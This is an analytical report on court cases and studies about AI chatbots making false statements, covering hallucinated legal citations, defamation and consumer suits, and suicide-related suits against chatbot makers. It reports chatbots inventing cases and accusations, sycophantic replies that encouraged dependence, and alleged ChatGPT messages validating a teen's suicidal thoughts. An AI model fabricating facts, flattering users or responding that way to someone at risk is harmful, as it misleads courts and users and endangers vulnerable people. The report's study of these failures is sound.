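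Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case is a small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That fairly describes the cases in the list, but it does not measure a small firm's risk, which depends on what share of AI-assisted filings come from small firms. Small firms account for 90% of the cases. If they also write 90% of the filings, their risk is the same as that of larger firms. If they write 60%, their risk is six times as high, because they have 90% of the cases on 60% of the filings, while larger firms have 10% of the cases on 40%. Nobody in this debate knows the real share. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so at least part of the 90% reflects how many lawyers work in them.

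Even so, small firms may well run a higher risk, because large firms have full database subscriptions, which the firm in *Mata* lacked, and junior staff to check briefs. The sample also counts five lawyers more than once, including one who appears in four cases within 30 days.

The finding about ChatGPT is even weaker. ChatGPT accounts for half of the named tools but is named in only 16% of all the cases. The cases that name a tool are probably not typical, since the name usually comes from a lawyer who has admitted what happened. ChatGPT is also the best-known chatbot, so it would lead this table even if it made up cases no more often than its competitors.

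### A steep rise, then fewer cases each quarter

Bloomberg Government reported a total of about 712 decisions in 2025, nine-tenths of them written that year. The total has more than tripled since.

| Date of count | Cases worldwide | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |
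| November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Demir adds that 1,264 of the 2,203 cases date from 2026, and writes that the cases keep growing. The cumulative total is growing, but the number of new decisions per quarter has been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to the time of writing in November. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for all earlier years. If nine-tenths of those belong to 2025, that year averaged a little over 210 a quarter, less than half the number in the first quarter of 2026.

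Part of this decline is probably an illusion, because Charlotin finds many decisions weeks or months after courts issue them. Courts had issued roughly 1,630 of the decisions in the November list by the middle of May (944 from earlier years, 462 from the first quarter and about half of the second quarter's 435), but the page showed only 1,455 at the time. About a tenth were still missing, and most of those were presumably recent. The figures for the third and fourth quarters will therefore rise.

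The delay does not seem to explain all of the fall in the quarterly figures. Between 17 May and 10 October the total, which counts cases whatever their decision date, grew by five a day. From then until Robert's article appeared on 23 November, it grew by about 3.4 a day, or slightly more if the article's figure was already some days old. Growth therefore slowed by up to a third. Charlotin may have been searching less, but a real slowdown is likely, though smaller than the fall in the quarterly figures.

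Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". But lawyers and litigants wrote the filings months before the decisions. In *Mata*, nearly four months passed between the brief and the sanction. If that is typical, the decisions of spring 2026 mostly concern filings from the winter, and the start of the decline would reflect the models people were using around the end of 2025. Researchers at Princeton tested one of those models.

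### How often the models invent cases

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from a late-2023 release of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so they were a sensible choice for studying self-represented litigants. The prompts asked for legal documents similar to those in which courts had found fake citations. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the team checked all of them on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

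The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%. The rate then rose again, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). These rates are lower bounds on all citation errors, because the test did not catch real cases cited for points they do not support.

It is not clear why the rate rose. Part of the reason may be that newer models cite more obscure cases, on which they had less training text. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. But obscurity cannot be the whole explanation, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and still had the lowest error rates.

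The percentages do not measure the error rate of ordinary legal work. The team modelled its prompts on filings that had already gone wrong, and these may be harder than average. It also tested free default models, and a lawyer who pays for a stronger model connected to a legal database may get much better results. In a summary for a general audience, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* limits its conclusion to free or low-cost models, whose hallucination rates it describes as "likely not improving" in legal contexts.

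A low rate per citation can still mean a high rate per document. If each citation has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a document with n citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the best GPT-4o rate, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.9877^20) of containing at least one fake, compared with about 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. The number of citations matters as much as the model. At GPT-3.5's rate of 25%, a document with only five citations has a 76% chance of containing a fake, nearly the same as one with 20 citations from GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document, which offsets some of the improvement since GPT-3.5.

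The assumption of independence makes these figures too high. A model that knows little about a subject will probably invent several cases in the same document, and none in a document about a familiar subject. Suppose that all of GPT-5.1's false citations fell in one document out of five, and that about a third of the citations in those documents were false. The average would still be 6.57%, but only about 20% of the documents would contain a false citation. The true figure for these prompts is probably between 20% and 74%. The paper gives rates per citation, which aren't enough to narrow that range.

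UNC Law Library cites a much-quoted finding from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 journal article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, that legal research tools using retrieval-augmented generation hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Demir notes that this was the share of queries that produced a hallucination, and that sellers had marketed some of the tools as hallucination-free. The range cannot be compared with Princeton's 6.57%, which is a share of citations. The test covered Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and Pfefferkorn mentions that the researchers compared them with GPT-4, a 2023 model. The companies have since changed their products, so the range is weak evidence of how often the tools hallucinate at the end of 2026.

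More recent evidence suggests the problem has not gone away. The Sixth Circuit's *Farris* order of April 2026 involved Westlaw's CoCounsel. In October 2026, according to Demir, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The commercial tools that Afane and colleagues tested on unemployment insurance law also gave many wrong answers. Two court cases cannot establish a rate, though, and the unemployment insurance tests measured whether answers were right, not whether citations were real.

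Demir's multiple-choice test with missing holdings is the nearest thing to a follow-up of the Princeton experiment for the general models of late 2026. Of the six generative models, GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest, did worst, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. That is consistent with Charlotin's view that models have improved, although the six differ in price and maker as well as age. Picking a wrong holding from a list is also a different failure from inventing a case while drafting a brief.

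The experiments don't settle whether better models caused the slowdown. The one direct measurement of the free models from around the end of 2025 is evidence against that explanation. People may have been using better models than the free default, or something other than the models may have changed.

### Use, checking and detection

The number of cases in the list depends on four things, which multiply:

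recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing a false citation × share of those that nobody corrects before filing × share of the remainder that a court notices and discusses

The experiments provide evidence about only the second factor. A change in any of the others could have produced the rise in 2025 or the decline in 2026. For instance, if AI use rose by half while the share of faulty drafts fell by half, the list would shrink by a quarter, and a reader might wrongly conclude that people had lost interest in AI.

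AI use has almost certainly gone up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a Law360 survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms for the summer, said they used AI at work, compared with 80% a year earlier. The share of users rose by a fifth, which is far too little to account for a doubling of cases, but people who already used AI in 2025 may now be using it for many more documents. Summer associates also tend to work at larger firms, which make up a small part of the list.

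The survey does not help with self-represented litigants, who account for most of the citation cases. Hicks writes that they are turning to the same tools, often because they cannot get a lawyer. According to Liu and colleagues, a federal judge in Virginia observed in 2025 that AI makes long pleadings easier for them to draft and invented law more likely. The Princeton team expects easier drafting to increase the total number of filings. If it does, judges and opponents will have more citations to check even if the error rate falls.

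If a lawyer catches 95% of false citations before filing, a 20-citation brief written with GPT-5.1 has about a 6% chance of being filed with one, instead of 74%. Three years of fines and press coverage may have persuaded more lawyers to look up the cases they cite, which would reduce the count without any change in the models. There is not much evidence that this worked early on. Pfefferkorn found that dozens of cases had entered the list after the American Bar Association issued a formal warning in July 2024, and judges have justified heavier sanctions by saying that lighter ones had failed to deter anyone.

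Software has meanwhile made checking easier. The Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener and the publisher of Hicks's article, offers free tools for it, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Charlotin credits better "tools" for the decline, which may include products like these. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his page offers a demonstration of his checker, though his remark that hallucinations are not a major problem is unlikely to help sell it.

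Better detection and reporting of a problem that already existed probably contributed a good deal to the rise in 2025. Before Charlotin started his list in April of that year, a decision in a minor case could mention a fake citation without anyone outside the courtroom hearing of it. Charlotin told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months, and people began to send him cases. As judges and opposing lawyers read about the problem, they also had more reason to check citations that seemed odd. But better detection and reporting are unlikely to explain all of the growth, because Vaquill counts 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and Charlotin's searches cover earlier years too.

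Changes in detection may have started to lower the number of recorded cases in 2026. As models stop inventing whole cases, more of the remaining errors will be citations of real cases that do not support the point, which take much longer to find. These already appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir reports, or 42%. If errors are shifting toward this kind, the number of recorded cases can fall while the number of misleading citations stays the same. Judges who have seen many fake citations may also stop writing about new ones.

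Charlotin concludes that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". The comparison usually used to support this view is poor. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, sets about 955 documented hallucinations against roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. But many of those 40 million cases ended without anyone writing a legal argument, and in many others nobody used AI. The figure also leaves out hallucinations that nobody noticed.

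Hallucinated citations in scientific papers have been counted better than those in court filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including those that no reader had complained about. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, after a sharp rise that followed the spread of language models. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Courts may catch a larger share, because the opposing side in a lawsuit has a reason to look. Finding out would require checking every citation in a random sample of briefs.

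## Companies sued over false statements by their chatbots

A customer misinformed by a chatbot, or a stranger accused of a crime in its output, can sue the company that runs the chatbot. In contrast, when a lawyer files case law invented by a chatbot, the court penalises the lawyer, and the company is not a party. Suits against the company raise the questions of whether the output was false, whether anyone relied on it, and who was responsible for it, but courts often decide a case without settling all three.

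### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot told passengers who had already travelled to apply for the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after the trip.

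Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the refund six days after the chat. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

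Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. He inferred carelessness from the website, without evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. The airline did not explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

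He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (On the tribunal's own figures the award is C$20 too low, because Rivers made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares.)

The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not establish what kind of technology gave the wrong answer. The chat also took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer service chatbots gave answers that employees had written in advance. If Air Canada's chatbot worked that way, a person wrote the wrong answer. *Moffatt* is therefore weak evidence about language models, but it is good evidence that a large company ran a customer channel without making sure that the answers matched its own policy, since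 the page that contradicted the chatbot was one click away.

### Invented qualifications at a German clinic

In a German case from May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm banned false claims made by a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, after a consumer association sued. In April 2025, the chatbot answered yes when asked whether the company's two managing directors, known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had that qualification. Two further answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

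Aesthetify admitted that the answers were wrong but denied that they counted as its own conduct. It said that an outside firm had built the chatbot to draw only on the clinic's web pages and list of common questions, which contained no false statement about the two men. If that is right, a form of retrieval-augmented generation produced false answers from accurate documents. The website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic held specialist titles, so the chatbot may have attributed those titles to the two men. The court did not have to test the company's account because, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), it held that responsibility did not depend on the data used to train or ground the chatbot.

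Aesthetify had also argued that its chatbot worked autonomously. But after the association complained, the company switched it off and had it reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The judges treated this easy repair as proof that the company controlled its chatbot. The repair is weaker evidence about reliability, because a filter on one word prevents one kind of false answer, and the chatbot could still get prices wrong.

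The test under German unfair competition law is whether a misleading statement is likely to influence consumers, so the association could win without showing that the chatbot had influenced any patient. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed. It also names the company as the defendant, although according to DLA Piper's headline the court held the doctors liable.

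DLA Piper knew of no American court that had decided a similar case by June 2026. Most American suits over what chatbots say to consumers concern other matters, including harm to mental health. A 2025 California law, AB 316, would bar a company in Air Canada's position from arguing that its AI system "autonomously caused the harm", although the company could still dispute causation, foreseeability and the plaintiff's share of the fault.

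### The accusation against Mark Walters

Chatbots can also harm people who have never used them. Defamation law covers false statements to a third person that damage someone's reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first well-known American defamation decision about a chatbot, the court ruled for OpenAI.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, wanted a summary of a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025) recounts that Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the same document, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not read it. After Riehl tried repeatedly, it summarized the suit anyway, describing it as a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer,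 whom it identified as the radio host Mark Walters, although the real suit did not accuse Walters of anything.

This exchange is better evidence about a language model than anything in *Moffatt*. The model summarised the complaint correctly when given the text, but invented the contents when it didn't have the text. But this is only one conversation, with a version of ChatGPT that is now more than three years old.

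Riehl already knew about the lawsuit, and within an hour and a half he had established that the summary was false. In May 2025 Judge Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as stating actual facts, and that a reader in Riehl's position could not. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses", in the order's words (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog).

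The judge also gave reasons unrelated to Riehl. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that releasing a product known to invent things was negligent. She answered that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters was also a public figure on gun rights, so he had to show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false. He had also admitted under questioning that the false summary did him no damage.

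The judge relied on testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to avoid such errors were "industry-leading", which Walters did not try to rebut. The testimony may well be correct, but an unopposed statement by one side's expert is weak evidence of how reliable ChatGPT was. Eric Goldman's blog objects that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court measures it, and that no suit of this kind can succeed if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim. The case was so weak on damages that it probably should not be given much weight.

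### Google's search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are passages of generated text that appear above the ordinary search results, with links to web pages. People may read them without having chosen to consult a chatbot, and many readers will never see a warning.

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also connected the publisher with other companies, listed the supposed tricks and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies. The main source, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. Legal briefs that misrepresent a case's holding contain the same kind of error,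 a claim that the cited source does not support.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on February 2, but a search eight days later still produced similar text. Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites, and that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The judges replied that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google's system had written it and added claims found in none of the sources. A false statement can still do harm even if a reader could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply that rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without the article. The judges also noted that nobody else had made the false connection, so if Google was not responsible, the two companies would have no one to sue.

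The warnings had helped OpenAI win in Georgia, but much the same argument failed in Munich, partly because the courts considered different readers. Judge Cason asked what an experienced journalist could have believed, while the German judges asked how an ordinary reader would take a self-contained text that gave no hint of being unreliable. The publishers also wanted an injunction rather than damages, so they did not have to prove that they had lost any customers. As companies, they could not use EU data protection law, which gives individuals another way to complain about false statements.

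The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, so the plaintiffs had to make their facts credible rather than fully prove them. The court refused a few of the bans they requested. Google announced in June that it would appeal, calling the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026). Google could point to newer overviews that expressly told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm of a similar kind, but the court did not think this was enough. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the judges saw the system as a black box that might generate similar claims again at any time.

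Several American lawsuits make similar accusations against Google, and no court has yet decided whether they are true. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued in March 2025. It alleges that Google's AI-generated answers falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, and that no government body had ever done so. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading this. If the company can prove that, it will have the evidence of reliance that Walters lacked. A letter served with the complaint put the damage for 2024 at $24.7 million.

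The latest reported ruling in the case, from January 2026, concerns only where it will be heard. A federal judge held that Google had asked too late to move the case from state to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The case returned to Minnesota state court with the facts still in dispute.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google. He alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint alleges further false statements from the summer of 2026, long after he says he had notified Google. The activist Robby Starbuck also has a suit pending against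 Google, which failed to get it dismissed in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Rulings that deny a motion to dismiss are weak evidence of who will win. Walters survived such a motion in January 2024 but lost the case 16 months later. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is brief and gives no reasons.

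### Why verdicts do not measure reliability

| Case | Was the output false? | Did anyone rely on it? | Who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Yes, the airline admitted it | Yes, Moffatt bought tickets | Air Canada |
| Aesthetify | Yes, the company admitted it | Not needed | Aesthetify, subject to appeal |
| *Walters* | Yes | No, the reader disbelieved it | OpenAI not liable |
| Munich publishers | Yes, on a provisional view | Not needed | Google, which said it would appeal |
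| Wolf River | Alleged | Alleged, through cancelled contracts | Undecided |
| Keene | Alleged | Undecided | Undecided |

OpenAI won *Walters* even though ChatGPT had invented the accusation. By the judge's reasoning, a developer could win every such case, no matter how often its model made false accusations, as long as readers always recognized them as false.

Google has won cases in Germany for different reasons. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a claim by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about a medical procedure because it found the text, read as a whole, was not false, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. In June 2026 a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark dispute over overviews that pointed readers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz notes that the overviews largely matched the search results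 below them, and that the legal issue was whether Google had used the trademarks in its own advertising.

Counting results would give OpenAI one win in one case, which concerned a false answer, and Google two wins in three, although neither of Google's wins involved a proven falsehood. Losses are also hard to interpret. The most famous is Air Canada's, and the chatbot in that case may not have used a language model.

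## Chatbots in cases of self-harm and harm to minors

A court can check a chatbot's statement about air fares against the airline's rules. A conversation that preceded a suicide is harder to judge, because much of what the chatbot wrote was neither true nor false. The family has to show that the messages, often exchanged over many months, contributed to the death, and that a better product would have responded differently. No court has decided either point in the two best-known American cases, one of which settled in January 2026 while the other is still pending.

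### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer began using it in April 2023, at 14, and died by suicide less than a year later. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where both founders had worked before and later worked again. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children engaged (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

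In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted three exchanges from the complaint. In the first, Sewell tells a *Game of Thrones* character that his world is cruel but he will keep living so they can be together. The character asks him to stay loyal and ignore other women. The second is a sexualised scene with another character. In the third, moments before his death, he asks the first character what it would say if he came home now, and it asks him to do so.

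In the messages quoted, neither side mentions suicide, and "home" could be a line in a love story, though anyone who knows what followed will read it as death. The exchange is much stronger evidence if Sewell had already given a warning. Garcia testified that he had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and that it never told him to talk to a human who could help. She also said that he wrote other messages in his last minutes. Her lawyers had read them, but she was not allowed to because the company claimed them as trade secrets, so the public record may be missing the messages that matter most.

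In May 2025 Conway let most of the suit proceed. As is usual at that stage, she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Character Technologies argued that its users have a free-speech right to receive what the chatbot writes, and that the app is not a product under product liability law. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech "at this stage". According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she accepted that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Missing age checks are one such defect. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

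In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it does. He also thinks that evidence might change some of the rulings. Google's staff had raised concerns about an earlier chatbot, which the company declined to release in 2021, and Conway inferred from those concerns that Google knew of a defect. At that stage of the case, she could not consider anything either company later did about them.

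In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury heard the evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability and that the companies have not disclosed the terms. The settlement is thus weaker evidence than a consent order, whose terms are public.

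### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their main allegations, listed in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025), are that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, helped him hide an earlier attempt and offered to draft a note. The parents also allege that Altman brought forward the release of the model, GPT-4o, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2025).

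Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* quotes a passage from the logs in which ChatGPT compared itself with Adam's brother. ChatGPT wrote that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was "still your friend".

Tech Policy Press reports that the complaint also contains figures from OpenAI's monitoring software. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

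The flags are better evidence than the figure of 1,275, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention of suicide. Any one flag could be a false alarm, but if the scores are roughly accurate as probabilities, at least 90 of the 181 messages were flagged correctly. Software that added up the flags on one account would almost certainly have detected the pattern. If the figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger, and the failure lay in the product's design, because the product did too little in response.

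In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed it had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse, since its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm. It filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading of them.

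The two accounts do not contradict each other on referrals to help. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the parents, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, which could be true even if it made a hundred referrals.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits and paused them all until a judge was appointed to manage them. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), decides nothing about ChatGPT itself. According to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), there were about two dozen suits by July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Basic legal questions also remained open. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against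 OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the court agreed, strict product liability would not apply.

### Suits over danger to other people

Some other suits concern victims who may never have used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit brought for his estate centres on whether it contributed to his. In a purely procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge declined to put the federal suit on hold for the state one (Daily Journal, 2026).

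In the same month, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and a state judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). A temporary order like this rests on urgency and a first look at the evidence. Controlling who has an account can reduce the danger alleged here, whereas the Raines' complaint is mostly about how ChatGPT replied.

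One of the settled suits against Character.AI alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

### The evidence for each alleged failure

The complaints describe what went wrong in similar terms, partly because the same lawyers wrote many of them. Two groups that represent Garcia, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, also asked the California courts to group the ChatGPT cases. Their petition criticises ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, long conversations and constant availability. Two months earlier, Garcia had given senators nearly the same list about Character.AI. The complaints therefore don't independently confirm one another, and the companies' own statements are more useful evidence.

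On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI confirmed in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This is likely because a long, intimate exchange can outweigh what the model learned in training about how to respond. The post is about ChatGPT in general, but the sealed transcripts could show whether ChatGPT referred Adam to help less often as his conversations went on.

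A related weakness in how developers test chatbots is that scoring replies one at a time can miss conversations that end in harm without any single message breaking a safety rule. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to this problem in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which classifies 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. They attribute one of these, Sewell's death, to overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, but their source is a news article, so the label adds little to the evidence about his case. They also treat their findings about types of failure as provisional, because their two coders agreed only moderately on them (0.67 on a scale where 0.8 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions).

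There is also good evidence that ChatGPT agreed with users too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, validated their doubts and reinforced negative emotions. Adam died two weeks before the update came out, so it cannot explain his conversations. But in August 2025 OpenAI wrote more broadly that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This statement supports the suits over delusions, but only by showing that the alleged failure exists.

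The quoted logs contain language that encourages dependence, in the request for loyalty and the comparison with a brother. Sewell had also written in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. It is less clear that either company intended this. Garcia cites a podcast on which Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, said the product would "replace your mom", but he may have been joking. Internal documents would be better evidence of intent, but the settlement makes Character.AI's less likely to become public.

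The failure to direct users to help differs in each case. Garcia says that Character.AI had no mechanism for protecting her son or alerting an adult. ChatGPT had one, but the Raines allege that it worked inconsistently and that the conversation continued after each referral.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. American federal courts do not allow a plaintiff to use a later change like this to prove that the original product was defective, since companies might otherwise delay fixes. The ban does show that Character.AI could restrict minors' access when it chose to.

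Weak age checks are the only alleged failure on which a regulator has made a finding, and that finding concerns a different product, Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for breaking EU data protection law. It found that until February 2023, when it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, Replika had no way to verify users' ages, although Luka said it excluded minors. Luka later introduced an age-verification system, but checks found that it was still deficient. The authority also found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data. It did not decide whether Replika had harmed any child.

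The evidence on age in the American cases is mixed. According to Garcia's complaint, app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up until mid-2024, which old store listings could confirm. Sewell was older than that, so a check that only enforced the rating would have let him in. OpenAI's rules allowed Adam, who was 16, to use ChatGPT with a parent's consent. His family wants OpenAI to verify users' ages and obtain that consent.

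### Letters, orders and lawsuits from American regulators

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in their states, began with letters. In August 2025, 44 of them warned that they would hold AI companies accountable for knowingly harming children. The following month the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about Adam's death and the deaths of Soelberg and his mother. They stated that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work", but this was not a finding, because they had held no hearing at which OpenAI could contest it. Later in September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In December more than 40 attorneys general asked AI companies for better safeguards against sycophantic and delusional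 output. The letters contain concerns and demands but are not legally binding.

The FTC also acted in September 2025, ordering seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' engagement. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer, but the orders contain no findings. (The FTC's subpoenas of 2026 over safety incidents are a separate matter.)

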